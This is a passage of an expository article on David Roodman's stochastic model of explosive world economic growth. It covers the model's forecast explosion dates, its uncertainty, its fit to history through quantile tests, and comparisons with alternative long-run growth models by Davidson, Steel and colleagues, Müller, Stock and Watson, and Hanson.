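Half of the paths explode between 2043 and 2051. The distribution's late tail is longer than its early one but still falls off quickly. A path avoids exploding between 2019 and 2100 only if its G is below 8.0, which has a probability of about five in a million.

The range is this narrow because, in the model, the economy is already so close to exploding. Leaving depreciation aside, the wait has a 90% chance of falling between 0.73 and 1.43 times its median, whatever the starting level of output, so a longer median wait means a wider range of dates. For an economy starting from the 1.6 billion dollars of 10,000 BCE, Roodman puts the median explosion in 1527 CE. By the full formula, 5% of such paths explode by about 1900 BCE and 95% by about 7400 CE, a range of more than nine thousand years, compared with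 twenty for paths that start in 2019. Depreciation also matters much more from the ancient starting point, where it delays the median by over a thousand years.

About 57% of the model's paths from 10,000 BCE explode by 2019, so under the model it is unremarkable that actual gross world product has not yet exploded.

### How much the shocks matter

Without noise and depreciation, the explosion comes 25.4 years after 2019, in 2044. Adding noise moves the median date to 2047 and the average wait to 28.4 years. The shocks therefore mainly spread out the possible dates and delay the explosion by only two or three years.

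The delay arises because a negative shock to output lengthens the wait by more than an equal positive shock shortens it. In the version without noise, the remaining wait is proportional to Y^(−B). If output in 2019 had been 10% higher, the wait of 25.4 years would have been 1.3 years shorter, and if output had been 10% lower, it would have been 1.5 years longer. Shocks of equal size in both directions therefore lengthen the average wait slightly. The same asymmetry produces Itô's correction.

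If σ is doubled, making the shocks larger, while s and B stay the same, the median explosion date moves to 2057 and the 90% range widens to 2038 to about 2113. Nearly all of the widening is at the late end, which moves by more than half a century. The chance of reaching 2100 without an explosion rises from five in a million to about 8%. The near-certainty of an explosion this century therefore depends heavily on the estimated size of the shocks, and on the shocks continuing to follow the same rule as output grows.

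The fitted equation allows for paths that never explode, but at the estimated noise level, the shocks are too small to offset the trend for more than a few decades.

### Errors in the estimates and in the model

The range from 2039 to 2059 does not include uncertainty about the four estimated parameters, and other values would fit the data nearly as well. Roodman calculates a standard error of 8.1 years for the median explosion year, so in the plain-language companion he gives the estimate as 2047, plus or minus 16 years with 95% confidence.

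That range measures only how precisely the data determine the median explosion date, not when the explosion itself could happen. More and better data would narrow it, but even if the parameters were known perfectly, the possible explosion dates would still be spread over two decades, because nobody can know the future shocks.

To account for both random shocks and parameter uncertainty, Roodman simulated 10,000 paths forward from 2019, each with a different set of parameters drawn at random according to the uncertainty in the estimates. He presents the results as a chart of possible GWP levels, without percentiles for the explosion date. As a rough estimate, if shocks and parameter errors each independently lengthen or shorten the time until the explosion by some percentage, the 90% range widens to about 2034 to 2069.

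Even this wider range assumes the equation is correct. In a note to the companion piece, Roodman says the simulations leave out uncertainty about the model's structure. The standard error does not account for the possibility that the true process has a second variable, a scale effect that weakens as the economy grows, or a different kind of noise. The four fits all use the same equation, but their medians range from 2041 to 2073 depending on the data.

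The equation could also describe the past correctly and still stop applying at any time. Historical data cannot rule this out, so the probability that the equation will continue to apply has to come from outside the model.

### One chance in 10^69

The most extreme number in the forecast is the probability that an economy starting from the 2019 level never explodes. Roodman gives it as 8.36 × 10^−70, or about 10^−69. It follows from the full formula for T, which contains the logarithm of 1 − b·X₀/(a·G). If G is smaller than b·X₀/a, the quantity inside the logarithm is negative, and no explosion time exists. In the preferred fit,

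b·X₀/a ≈ 0.012

The probability of never exploding is therefore the chance that G, which has a median of 23.4, comes out below 0.012.

Output would have to fall from $74 trillion a year to near the balance point of $69 million, about a millionth of its present level, without exploding first. In a diffusion, this can happen only through an extremely long run of small negative shocks.

This probability is calculated as if the parameters were known exactly, and it is extremely sensitive to them. The data barely constrain b, which represents depreciation. Raising b by one standard error, with the other parameters fixed, multiplies the probability of never exploding by about 10^16, to roughly 10^−53. Lowering b by one standard error makes b negative, so that output tends to appreciate instead of depreciate, and the probability falls to exactly zero. In Roodman's table, the standard error of the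 probability is 48 times the probability. The other three fits give probabilities from 4 × 10^−154 to 7 × 10^−44.

Since a diffusion moves without jumps, the model also cannot represent a war or pandemic that suddenly destroys most of the economy. A catastrophe from which the economy never recovered, with a one-in-a-billion chance of happening, would be about 10^60 times as likely as all the outcomes to which the model gives a combined probability of 10^−69.

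Doubt about the equation matters even more. Suppose someone is 99% confident that the fitted model will keep describing world output, and thinks there is an even chance of no explosion if it doesn't. The 1% of doubt then gives them an overall probability of no explosion of 0.5%. Changing the model's own probability of no explosion from 10^−69 to 10^−20 or 10^−150 would make no visible difference to that result. The 10^−69 figure is a correct calculation about random shocks within one equation, but it is almost no guide to how confident anyone should be in the forecast.

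### A date that keeps moving

Roodman's median explosion year is 2031 when the data end in 2000 and 2047 when they end in 2019. Over those 19 years, the median wait shrank by only three years, from 31 to 28.

The shift occurred because output grew more slowly than the model predicted and because the new observations changed the estimated parameters. Applying the parameters estimated from the full data to GWP in 2000 separates the two effects and gives a median of about 2041. By this measure, the new parameters account for about ten of the sixteen years, and slow growth after 2000 accounts for the other six.

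The same calculation works for later years with newer growth rates from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2025) reports that the world economy shrank by 2.7% in 2020, then grew by 6.6% in 2021, 3.8% in 2022, 3.5% in 2023 and 3.3% in 2024. Growth for 2025 is 3.5% in the IMF's July 2026 figures, as tabulated by the Australian Industry Group (2026). The IMF's October forecast for 2026 is 3.1%, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

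Together, these rates raise GWP by 23% from its 2019 level, to about $90.5 trillion in 2026. The model's central projection for 2026, starting from 2019, was about $123 trillion. Every row of the table uses the parameters of the preferred fit, so only the level of output changes.

| Starting year | GWP (billion dollars) | Median wait (years) | Median explosion year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 5,318 | 118 | 2068 |
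| 1960 | 8,407 | 92 | 2052 |
| 1970 | 13,751 | 70 | 2040 |
| 1980 | 20,026 | 57 | 2037 |
| 1990 | 27,133 | 48 | 2038 |
| 2000 | 36,806 | 41 | 2041 |
| 2010 | 53,704 | 33 | 2043 |
| 2019 | 73,640 | 28 | 2047 |
| 2026 | about 90,500 | 25 | 2051 |

With output starting at its 2026 level, random shocks give a 90% range of explosion dates from 2044 to 2061. In the seven years since 2019, the median wait until the explosion has fallen by three years.

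Between 1950 and 1980 the median date moved three decades closer, because output grew faster than the model predicted given its level. Since then the date has been moving away. To keep the date fixed, the wait until it must fall by one year every year, which requires output to grow at a rate of about 1/(B × wait). In 1980 that rate was 3.2% a year, close to the world economy's actual growth over the following decade. By 2019 it was 6.6%. The required rate rises as the wait gets shorter, so growth at any constant rate eventually becomes too slow to keep the date from moving away.

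A new fit would probably give a date later than 2051. That figure includes the effect of slow growth on the level of output but not on the parameters, and the parameters accounted for most of the shift between the fits ending in 2000 and 2019. A new fit would also have to deal with the pandemic, because the fall in output in 2020 and the rebound in 2021 are the kind of short-term swing that led Roodman to keep only one observation a decade.

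For the median explosion date to stay at 2051, GWP would have to grow by nearly 8% in 2027. If it grows by 3% instead, the median date moves a little over half a year later, and it will keep moving later as long as growth stays at 3%. After 25 years of 3% growth, GWP would be about $189 trillion in 2051, and the same equation would then give a median explosion date of about 2067.

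## How the noise term absorbs past accelerations and stalls

The model's equation has no term for plagues, steam engines or falling birth rates, so any growth or decline that the drift does not produce counts as noise. The slow growth since 1980, which has pushed back the median explosion year, can therefore only be a run of negative shocks in the model.

A model with enough noise can fit almost any history, so fitting ours is weak evidence for the model. Roodman therefore checks whether the departures from the trend behave as random shocks would.

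### Where each observation falls

Given one value of GWP and the time until the next, the fitted model produces a probability distribution for the next value. An observation's quantile is its position in that distribution, from 0 for the lowest to 100 for the highest. If the model is right, the quantiles should be spread evenly, with about a tenth below 10, another tenth between 10 and 20, and so on. A quantile of 98 does not by itself count against the model, since one observation in fifty should be that high. Each quantile should also be independent of the one before, because the shocks in separate periods are independent and the starting level already reflects all earlier shocks.

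A shortcut gives the quantile to within about one point. It uses the transformed variable X = Y^(−B), which falls to zero as output goes to infinity. Leaving out the tiny depreciation term, rescale the values of X at the start and end of an interval of t years:

λ = X₀/(a·t)

x = X₁/(a·t)

From Roodman's formulas for the moments of the distribution, x is then roughly normal, with

mean = λ + ν + 1

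variance = 2λ + ν + 1

In the preferred fit, ν + 1 is −22.8, so the expected fall in x is 22.8 over any interval. The interval's length matters through λ, which is large for short intervals and makes the noise large compared with the expected fall. A table of the normal distribution gives the percentage of outcomes with a lower x than the actual one. Because a low X means high output, the quantile of GWP is 100 minus that percentage.

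Take the century of the Black Death, when GWP went from 198 billion dollars in 1300 to 190 billion in 1400:

X₀ = 198^(−0.552) ≈ 0.0540

X₁ = 190^(−0.552) ≈ 0.0552

a·t = 0.00000318 × 100 = 0.000318

These give a λ of about 170 and an x of about 174. The mean is 170 − 23 = 147 and the standard deviation is √317, or 17.8. The actual x is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. That is higher than 93% of possible outcomes, so GWP is at the 7th percentile.

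The table applies the same method to other intervals, using Roodman's data and the preferred fit. The two oldest rows include depreciation, which matters over such long spans. GWP is in billions of 1990 dollars.

| Interval | GWP at start | Central prediction | Actual GWP at end | Quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 1.6 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 8 |
| 4000–3000 BCE | 2.9 | 3.6 | 5.9 | 98 |
| 200–400 CE | 88 | 124 | 88 | 7 |
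| 1200–1300 | 198 | 257 | 198 | 10 |
| 1300–1400 | 198 | 257 | 190 | 7 |
| 1400–1500 | 190 | 245 | 274 | 69 |
| 1700–1820 | 397 | 650 | 741 | 66 |
| 1820–1870 | 741 | 970 | 1,128 | 74 |
| 1870–1913 | 1,128 | 1,520 | 2,767 | 98 |
| 1913–1940 | 2,767 | 3,750 | 5,013 | 87 |
| 1940–1950 | 5,013 | 5,830 | 5,318 | 28 |
| 1950–1960 | 5,318 | 6,210 | 8,407 | 95 |
| 1970–1980 | 13,751 | 18,000 | 20,026 | 67 |
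| 1990–2000 | 27,133 | 40,900 | 36,806 | 35 |
| 2010–2019 | 53,704 | 94,000 | 73,640 | 23 |

### Plague and industry as luck

In the companion article, Roodman calls the dips in the simulated histories "statistical Black Deaths". The interval containing the real Black Death is an unlucky draw but not an extreme one, since about one interval in fourteen should turn out as badly. The century before it, which ended decades before the plague reached Europe, is at the 10th percentile. The model therefore barely distinguishes a century with the Black Death from one with flat population estimates.

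The change in world output between 1300 and 1400 is unremarkable under the model, partly because of the data. Output falls by only 4% in Roodman's series, because the figure covers the whole world and the whole century. The model's range is also very wide. Starting from 198 billion dollars, 90% of paths end the century between about 185 and 385 billion, a range that runs from a 7% decline to a near doubling.

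The model has no mechanism for Malthusian recovery, so the recovery in the fifteenth century also counts as luck. Growth that century was 44%, against a central prediction of 29%, which makes it a separate and mildly favourable draw of the noise term.

In the model, the industrial revolution requires several favorable random draws in a row. From 1700 to 1913, GWP rose sevenfold, while the central prediction was an increase of about 2.7 times. Treated as a single interval, this growth falls at about the 92nd percentile of the model's predictions, so about one history in twelve would grow at least as much. The same equation, with the same four parameters and noise, thus covers both medieval farming and Victorian factories.

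Unlike a curve fitted to dates, the random model gives each episode a probability, and none of those in the table is below 1%.

### Surprises that come in runs

Roodman checks the first property, an even spread, with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the share of quantiles below any level and the share expected under an even spread. By the shortcut, that gap is about 14 percentage points for the preferred fit. With 35 observations, the fit would fail at the usual 5% level if the gap reached about 23 points. Roodman reports a p-value of 0.49, so a correct model would produce a gap at least this large about half the time.

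The fits with one observation per decade pass the test, but Roodman suggests this may be only because they have so few observations. With the 97 observations in the series that includes annual data, a gap of 14 points would be on the edge of failing.

The second property, independence, fails. Roodman's test for correlation between successive quantiles gives a p-value of 0.007, so independent draws would show a correlation at least this strong less than 1% of the time.

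| Period | Quantiles of the successive observations |
|---|---|
| 10,000 to 5000 BCE | 8 |
| 5000 to 200 BCE | 82, 98, 87, 59, 86, 61 |
| 200 BCE to 1000 CE | 22, 19, 7, 16, 24, 23, 22, 28, 31 |
| 1000 to 1700 | 73, 41, 10, 7, 69, 38, 17 |
| 1700 to 1940 | 66, 74, 98, 87 |
| 1940 to 1950 | 28 |
| 1950 to 2019 | 95, 92, 67, 44, 35, 35, 23 |

Six high values are followed by nine low ones. The series crosses the midpoint of 50 only ten times, while independent draws would cross it about 17 times. The correlation between consecutive quantiles is about 0.47.

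The early runs may come partly from how historians made their estimates. Filling in population between two better-known dates tends to produce a smooth line, which makes neighbouring growth rates similar. For instance, Roodman's population figures rise by exactly ten million in each century from 500 to 800 CE. This cannot explain the modern runs, which rest on much better data and are the ones Roodman singles out. The quantiles climb through 1820, 1870 and 1913, and decline steadily from 1960 onwards. The same equation, fitted to world population alone, also passes the first test and fails the second.

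If the quantiles were uneven, the shocks would have the wrong size or shape. If they are correlated, a slow interval makes another slow one more likely than the equation implies, so errors accumulate in the same direction over several intervals instead of partly cancelling. If the correlation of 0.47 faded geometrically from one interval to the next, the accumulated effect of many shocks would spread about 1.7 times as widely as with independent shocks. The 20-year range of explosion dates, which assumes independence, would be too narrow.

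### Predicting only from earlier data

All of these quantiles use parameters fitted to the entire series, so those for the nineteenth century come from a model already fitted to that century's data. As Roodman explains, this is the right way to test the model's fit, but it cannot show whether an event broke with what came before.

Roodman refit the model for each date, using only the earlier observations. For 1820, the fit uses data up to 1700, and 10,000 simulated paths run forward from there. As in the forecast from 2019, each path has its own randomly drawn parameters. The estimation often fails for early dates because there are few observations, but it becomes stable around 1500. The companion article shows the results for 14 dates from 1600 to 2019.

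When the model is fit only to earlier data, GWP in 1820 is at the 95th percentile of the simulated paths, compared with the 66th when it is fit to the full series. The values for 1870 and 1913 are also above the 90th percentile, even though the fits for those dates include the fast growth that came just before. In 14 independent draws, the chance of finding three in a row above the 90th percentile is about 1%. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, and that the model is not flexible enough for an event as large and sudden as the industrial revolution.

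The agricultural and industrial revolutions look like small deviations from a straight line in the plot, but the line runs close to the industrial revolution because it was fitted to data that include that period. Someone who had estimated the same equation in 1700 would have called the growth of the next two centuries very unlikely.

Recent growth, by contrast, has been below the forecasts. In the paper, Roodman describes the observations since 1960 as low, and the companion article points to four low values in a row from 1990 to 2019. Fits that include the industrial revolution and the postwar boom have a stronger scale effect and predict that growth will keep speeding up. The fit to data ending in 2000, for example, has a B of 0.595 rather than 0.552. Growth then levelled off and fell short of these higher predictions.

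### The middle of a very wide range

The abstract of Roodman's paper reports a more favourable result: most observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the predicted distributions. This is different from the quantile check, in which only three of the 35 observations fall in that range, compared with the seven expected from an even spread.

Roodman ran 10,000 paths from the starting value of $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE and found that actual GWP mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of all the paths at each date. The paths spread so far apart over thousands of years that even this middle fifth covers a huge range, so GWP can stay within it without the model having predicted history closely. With the parameters fixed at their best estimates, the middle fifth runs from about $27 billion to $143 billion in 1 CE, when actual GWP was $78 billion. Over a quarter of the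 paths have already exploded by then. Roodman's simulations also vary the parameters, which spreads the paths further.

By 2019 the percentiles are even less informative. About 57% of the paths have exploded, so every finite level of output is below the 43rd percentile. Actual GWP of 73.6 trillion dollars is at about the 42nd. If the world economy had not grown since 1820, output in 2019 would have been a hundredth of what it was, but still at about the 38th percentile.

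The observations all belong to one path, so they are not independent successes. A path that is near the middle of the simulations in 1500 will usually be near the middle in 1600. The parameters were also fitted to that path, so typical simulations should look at least somewhat like it. The comparison can still expose a bad fit, as it does for GWP per person. For GWP, it shows only that the fitted equation can produce a takeoff within several thousand years of the actual one.

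### Ten points of volatility

The annual figures since 1950, which the preferred fit mostly leaves out, show the size of the shocks directly. In the next table, expected growth and modelled volatility are calculated from output at the start of each period. The actual swings are the standard deviation of annual growth within the period.

| Period | Expected growth per year | Actual growth per year | Modelled volatility | Actual swings |
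|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1960 | 1.7% | 4.7% | 4.9 points | 1.0 point |
| 1960–1970 | 2.2% | 5.0% | 5.5 points | 1.1 points |
| 1970–1980 | 2.8% | 3.8% | 6.3 points | 1.6 points |
| 1980–1990 | 3.5% | 3.1% | 7.0 points | 1.1 points |
| 1990–2000 | 4.1% | 3.1% | 7.6 points | 1.1 points |
| 2000–2010 | 4.9% | 3.9% | 8.3 points | 1.9 points |
| 2010–2019 | 6.0% | 3.6% | 9.2 points | 0.4 points |

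By 2019 the model's expected growth is about 7%, with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. The economy actually grew by 2.9%, which is well within one standard deviation, so 2019 is a normal year under the model. All 69 annual growth rates from 1951 to 2019, including the one for the 2009 recession, are within one standard deviation of the expected rate. If the noise were the right size, about 22 would have been outside that range.

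The model's shocks are far too large for any single year, but its quantiles for whole decades spread about as widely as they should. As the table shows, GWP grew three percentage points faster than expected every year in the 1950s, which left it 35% above the central prediction by 1960. In the 2010s, growth fell short by more than two points a year. These gaps are steady within a decade and change slowly between decades as expected growth rises past the actual rate. The equation can account for them only through the noise term, so the estimate of σ has to be large enough to cover them.

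Independent shocks accumulate only with the square root of time. Annual growth since 1950 has varied with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, and independent shocks of that size would add up to only about 4% of output in a decade, far less than the 35% of the 1950s. Growth that varies little from year to year but stays far from the prediction for decades suggests that the expected rate is wrong or that the growth rate itself drifts slowly, rather than that large random shocks keep hitting the economy.

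The model can be defended in part, because a single value of σ has to cover twelve thousand years, and the decades since 1950 have had no world wars. There are no annual GWP figures for the first half of the twentieth century, when the swings were surely larger. Maximum likelihood also penalizes excess noise, because a wider distribution lowers the probability density of every observation near its centre. If a smaller σ had made the whole series more probable, the estimate would have been smaller. But volatility in this model rises with output, so the modern economy should be the most volatile in history, and it has been remarkably steady.

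The noise term assigns the Black Death and the industrial revolution a reasonable probability, but it would have done the same for many histories that never happened, so it accommodates these episodes more than it explains them. It also means that refuting the forecast would take a long time. Starting from 2019, 90% of the model's paths reach between about 85 and 390 trillion dollars in 2029. A decade of 3% growth would bring GWP to 99 trillion, at about the 11th percentile, which is not low enough to refute the model. GWP in 2026, at about 90.5 trillion, is at about the 16th percentile of the forecast from 2019. Only the run of declining values, which is now one value longer, counts heavily against the model.

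Roodman acknowledges that richer models account better for both the industrial revolution and the slow, steady growth of recent decades. His example is Oded Galor and David Weil's unified growth theory, in which fertility, education and technology affect one another. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker where Roodman developed the model, has published an explanation of the recent period that does not involve luck, in which the loop from output to people to ideas broke around 1880 and growth has been roughly constant since about 1900. This timing fits the world as a whole less well, since GWP growth in Roodman's series kept rising until the 1960s as poorer countries caught up. But a broken loop would produce the long decline seen in the quantiles, relative to a model in which the loop still operates.

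### If slow growth is not bad luck

In a post on the model, also published on LessWrong, Tom Davidson works out how much the forecast depends on treating recent growth as a temporary shortfall. The model puts growth in 2020 at 7%, while the richest economies grow at roughly 2%. Going from 2% to 7% takes about 1.8 doublings of the growth rate. Another 1.8 doublings lead to 24%, a kind of growth no economy at the technological frontier has ever had. Measured in doublings, the model therefore starts its forecast about halfway from 2% to explosive growth.

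The half it skips is also the slow half. Without noise and depreciation, the growth rate g equals s·Y^B, and it changes according to

dg/dt = B·g²

It follows that 1/g falls by B every year, and that the time needed to go from one growth rate to a higher one is

(1/g₁ − 1/g₂)/B

With a B of 0.552, speeding up from 2% to 7% takes 65 years, and going on from 7% to 24% takes only 18.

Davidson then adjusted the model to start from observed growth rates. In the unadjusted model, the median year in which growth first reaches 30% is 2043. One adjustment multiplies the growth rate at every moment by 2/7, so that growth in 2020 is 2%, and moves the median to 2110. Another uses a multiplier with a somewhat arbitrary timescale and gives dates between 2120 and 2140. Starting from 3.5%, about the average growth of GWP over the previous twenty years, gives a median of about 2075. This last figure is the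 fairest comparison because the model describes the whole world, not just its richest countries. It still more than doubles the time until 30% growth, from a little over 20 years to about 55.

For the next few decades, Davidson would give the adjusted versions more weight than the original. He does not present them as better models, and they may overcorrect if recent decades were unusually slow by chance.

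One reader of the post wondered whether the slowdown might be a measurement error. Real output is hard to measure when new products such as smartphones appear, so true growth may be higher than the official figures and closer to the model's. Davidson doubted that correcting for this would make the model fit. Statisticians face the same problem with the new goods of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, so a correction would not clearly raise recent growth relative to earlier growth. He also had the impression that economists' estimates of what people would pay for free services such as email and social media are too small to close the gap.

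The original and adjusted forecasts make opposite assumptions about how long a surprise lasts. In Roodman's equation, a surprise affects later growth only by changing the level of output, so growth should return to 7% at once, however long it has been at 3%. The adjusted forecasts multiply growth by a fixed fraction, which makes the shortfall permanent. The correlation of 0.47 between successive quantiles is evidence against the first assumption, but it does not support the second, because a permanent shortfall would have kept the quantiles low throughout. Past runs of high and low growth lasted for several observations and then ended, but they are too few, and the older ones too uncertain, to show how long the present one will last.

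## Other random models of long-run growth and what they predict

In Roodman's equation, growth depends on the size of the economy, surprises affect later growth only through the level of output, and the same rule applies throughout history. Other models each change one of these assumptions. Their forecasts range from another century of roughly 2% growth to an economy that doubles every two weeks.

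| Model | What determines growth | Data | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of GWP | Current output | World, 10,000 BCE to 2019 | Explosion, median year 2047 |
| Combinations of goods | Number of goods that people can combine | None fitted | Explosion or extinction, no date |
| Persistent growth rate | A slowly changing rate that returns to an average | 113 countries, 1900 to 2017 | Income per person grows by 1.1% to 3.0% a year for a century (67% range) |
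| Distinct phases | The phase the economy is in | World, 2 million BCE to 2000 | Perhaps a new phase within a century, with output doubling in about two weeks |

### Goods that combine into new goods

*Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman, 2019) models the number of distinct goods in an economy, from stone tools to space stations. People make new goods by combining old ones, as when someone tied a knife blade to a bone handle with sinew, and each new good can be combined again.

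With n goods, there are C(n, i) ways to choose i of them. Each such combination produces a new good at a small rate α_i, so new goods arrive at the total rate

λ_n = Σ α_i·C(n, i)

In the main version α_i = P·α^i, with α well below 1, so larger combinations succeed less often. The sum then simplifies to

λ_n = P·((1 + α)^n − 1)

The wait for the next good is random and averages 1/λ_n. Steel and colleagues' example starts with 10 goods and uses α = 0.01 and P = 1. The table extends it to larger numbers of goods. The last column gives the elasticity of the growth rate with respect to the number of goods, the counterpart of the scale effect B.

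| Goods | Average wait for the next good | Average time left until explosion | Scale effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | 242 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.59 | 47 | 0.58 |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 0.005 | 9.0 |

The waits between new goods shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite time. If goods never disappear, their number is therefore certain to become infinite in a finite time. At first the number grows almost exponentially, at about 1% per unit of time, because most new goods come from modifying a single old one. Later, most come from larger combinations. The scale effect rises without limit in this model, whereas Roodman's model keeps it constant throughout history.

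Steel and colleagues give the time to explosion a mean of 241.73 and a standard deviation of 12.26. The mean is right, but their own variance formula gives a standard deviation of about 28. The waits for the first five new goods alone give a standard deviation of 18.

Goods can also disappear, as carriages and harness shops did after the car was invented. Suppose each good vanishes at a rate μ. Steel and colleagues prove that the number of goods then either falls to zero or explodes, and that the average wait for one of these outcomes is finite. The number can't stay moderate forever, because there is always some chance that all the goods vanish before anyone invents another. Once there are many goods, inventions far outnumber losses, and an explosion soon becomes likely.

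In ten simulations with μ = 0.01, seven paths exploded and three died out. With 10 goods, the economy gains 0.105 goods per unit of time and loses 0.100, so the outcome is largely random. The standard formula for such processes gives a 49% chance of dying out from 10 goods and about 17% from 20. With 100 goods, gains exceed losses by 70%, and the economy usually explodes quickly. If μ were 0.02, the number of goods would tend to shrink whenever it was below about 127. This threshold resembles the unstable balance point in Roodman's equation, with lost goods in place of depreciation.

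The model is only loosely linked to economic data. Steel and colleagues compare it with charts of total and per-person world GDP over the past two thousand years, and point out the same long, flat stretch and sudden rise. They estimate no parameters, so the model gives no explosion date. It also has no rule for converting a number of goods into the value of output.

Treating output as proportional to the number of goods would not work with their example's parameters. If its 242 units of time represented twelve thousand years, the rise from 1,000 goods to infinity would take about three months. Other parameters would give a gentler acceleration, but someone would have to estimate them. Steel and colleagues also acknowledge that a different process could produce the same charts. The rate of invention might have been low and constant until outside changes, such as mass production and international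 trade, raised it over a century or two.

Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2024), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, fitted related equations with no noise term to data. If only pairs of items can combine, the growth rate is proportional to the number of items, so B is 1. They use this version for world population. Their curve for GDP from 700 to 2018 corresponds to a B of 0.5, close to Roodman's 0.552.

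Bellina and colleagues warn that the infinity comes from treating time as continuous. If the same model advances in fixed steps, the number of items is finite after every step, however fast it grows. Steel and colleagues count goods in whole numbers, and their model still explodes. The explosion requires that there be no minimum delay between inventions.

### Growth shocks that last for generations

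In *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics*, Müller, Stock and Watson (2019) forecast growth to help estimate the costs of climate change, which depend on incomes a century or more ahead. They used up to 118 years of data on GDP per person in each of 113 countries. Like Roodman, they tried to keep short-run swings out of their estimates. They smoothed each country's series to leave only movements lasting longer than about 14 years.

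The logarithm of income per person in country i is the sum of two parts:

y_i = f + c_i

The global factor f moves all countries together, and c_i is country i's position relative to f. Müller and colleagues tie the past values of f closely to average income in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. These positions drift back towards a common average, often over centuries. In a typical OECD country, a deviation takes more than 300 years to shrink by half.

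The global factor grows according to

change in f = m + short-lived noise

m = (1 − ρ)·μ + ρ·(last year's m) + new shock

Here m is the underlying growth rate, μ is its long-run average, and ρ is slightly below 1, so shocks to m fade slowly. Müller and colleagues assume that the half-life of a shock is between 50 and 150 years.

With a half-life of 100 years, ρ is 0.993. If underlying growth is one percentage point below its average after a slow half-century, the expected shortfall is still 0.71 points fifty years later and 0.5 points after a century. By then, the shortfall has left income at about half the level it would otherwise have reached.

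The model's central forecast is that world income per person will grow by 2.0% a year for a century, making people more than seven times as rich. The 67% range is 1.1% to 3.0% a year, which would multiply today's income by roughly three to twenty. For the United States, the range is 0.7% to 2.6%. Forecasting GWP from these figures would require adding population growth.

The width of these ranges depends heavily on judgement. Müller and colleagues had to guess in advance how much the underlying growth rate varies, and their guess for its standard deviation averaged about one percentage point. More than a century of data hardly changed that guess. When they allowed for more variation, the range widened and the central forecast fell, because the model then gave more weight to the slow OECD growth of the previous 25 years.

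They also tested the model by fitting it to data up to 1977, 1987 or 1997 and forecasting the years that followed. The forecasts of countries' relative positions from 1977 were too optimistic, with about half of the outcomes in the lowest quarter of the predicted range. Those from 1987 and 1997 did reasonably well. The global factor yields only six overlapping forecasts of 20 to 40 years, which is very little evidence of how well the model can forecast a century ahead.

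The model by Müller and colleagues could not have revealed an approaching explosion, because growth in it does not depend on how large or rich the world is. A lucky century makes people richer without speeding up later growth. All the shocks follow normal distributions with limited variance, which keeps income finite at every date. Even with the largest standard deviation they allow, two percentage points, an underlying growth rate of 30% would be 14 standard deviations above the average.

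The data also omit most of the evidence for acceleration. They begin in 1900, after the industrial revolution, and measure income per person, which leaves out the rise in population growth that accounts for much of the early acceleration in GWP. The model assumes there will be no explosion, so its moderate forecasts are not evidence against one.

### A few phases instead of one curve

The economist Robin Hanson describes history as a series of growth phases, each with its own constant growth rate. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, adds up several exponential terms:

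output = c₁·2^(t/D₁) + c₂·2^(t/D₂) + …

Each D is a doubling time. A term with a short doubling time can be negligible for thousands of years and then overtake the others. In a 2000 revision, Hanson fitted four terms to 54 estimates of world output, based mostly on De Long's series but with different population figures before 10,000 BCE.

| Phase | Doubling time | Largest term from |
|---|---|---|
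| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE |
| No clear interpretation | 58 years | 1730 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 |

The third term seems to be there only because the transition to industry was gradual, so Hanson prefers a version with three phases and an extra parameter for how sharp each transition is. In that version, industry doubles every 6.3 years but doesn't become the larger part of the economy until 2020.

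The preferred version has an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best superexponential curve, which reaches infinity in 2004. But we should expect the preferred version to fit more closely, because it has eight free parameters to the superexponential curve's three. Hanson also fits both to calendar dates by least squares, so we can't tell from the errors which model makes the data more probable.

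Hanson uses randomness only in the forecast, where he treats the next transition as another draw from the same distribution as the earlier ones. Growth sped up by a factor of roughly 150 to 240 at each transition, if one counts the shift from the slow growth of animal brains to the spread of human hunters. Another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks.

There are only three of these numbers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The same method predicts timing badly. If the industrial phase had lasted for as many doublings of output as the hunting or farming phase, the next phase would have begun in 1976 or 1996. The four-term version gives dates of 1963, 2032 and 2066. Its 15-year doubling time also implies that GWP should have grown 3.3-fold between 2000 and 2026, but it grew about 2.5-fold.

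A model with a finite number of exponential terms never reaches infinity. But in the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman observes that repeating Hanson's argument leads back to a singularity. If the next phase doubled output every two weeks and lasted for eight doublings, it would last 16 weeks. If growth then sped up by the same factor again, the following phase would last less than a day. If this pattern continued, infinitely many phases would fit into a finite time. Hanson considers an endless series unreasonable and asks only whether there might be one more phase.

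Ben Garfinkel's *Does economic history point toward a singularity* (2020) concludes that growth clearly sped up around the industrial revolution, but that a one-off transition between phases explains this at least as well as a long-standing trend. Kremer's early data are weak evidence for such a trend, since his figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE seem to go back to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. If the transition was a single event, history gives less reason to expect another acceleration.

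In a reply to the essay, Paul Christiano agrees that the figures for 1 to 1500 CE are too unreliable to show acceleration. A 50% error in the population for 1 CE would change the result. But he points out that growth kept accelerating after 1500, when the data are better, and that a constant rate fits this period badly. Neither writer fits a stochastic version of the phase model. Roodman knows of no simple differential equation that produces growth in episodes, and would like to find a stochastic one.

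Hanson suggests that the chance of discovering a new growth phase at any moment might be proportional to the size of the economy. In an economy growing exponentially, half of the accumulated chance of a discovery would then come from the latest doubling of output. Transitions would therefore tend to occur at a certain scale of output, though not at an exact date.

### Changing one assumption at a time

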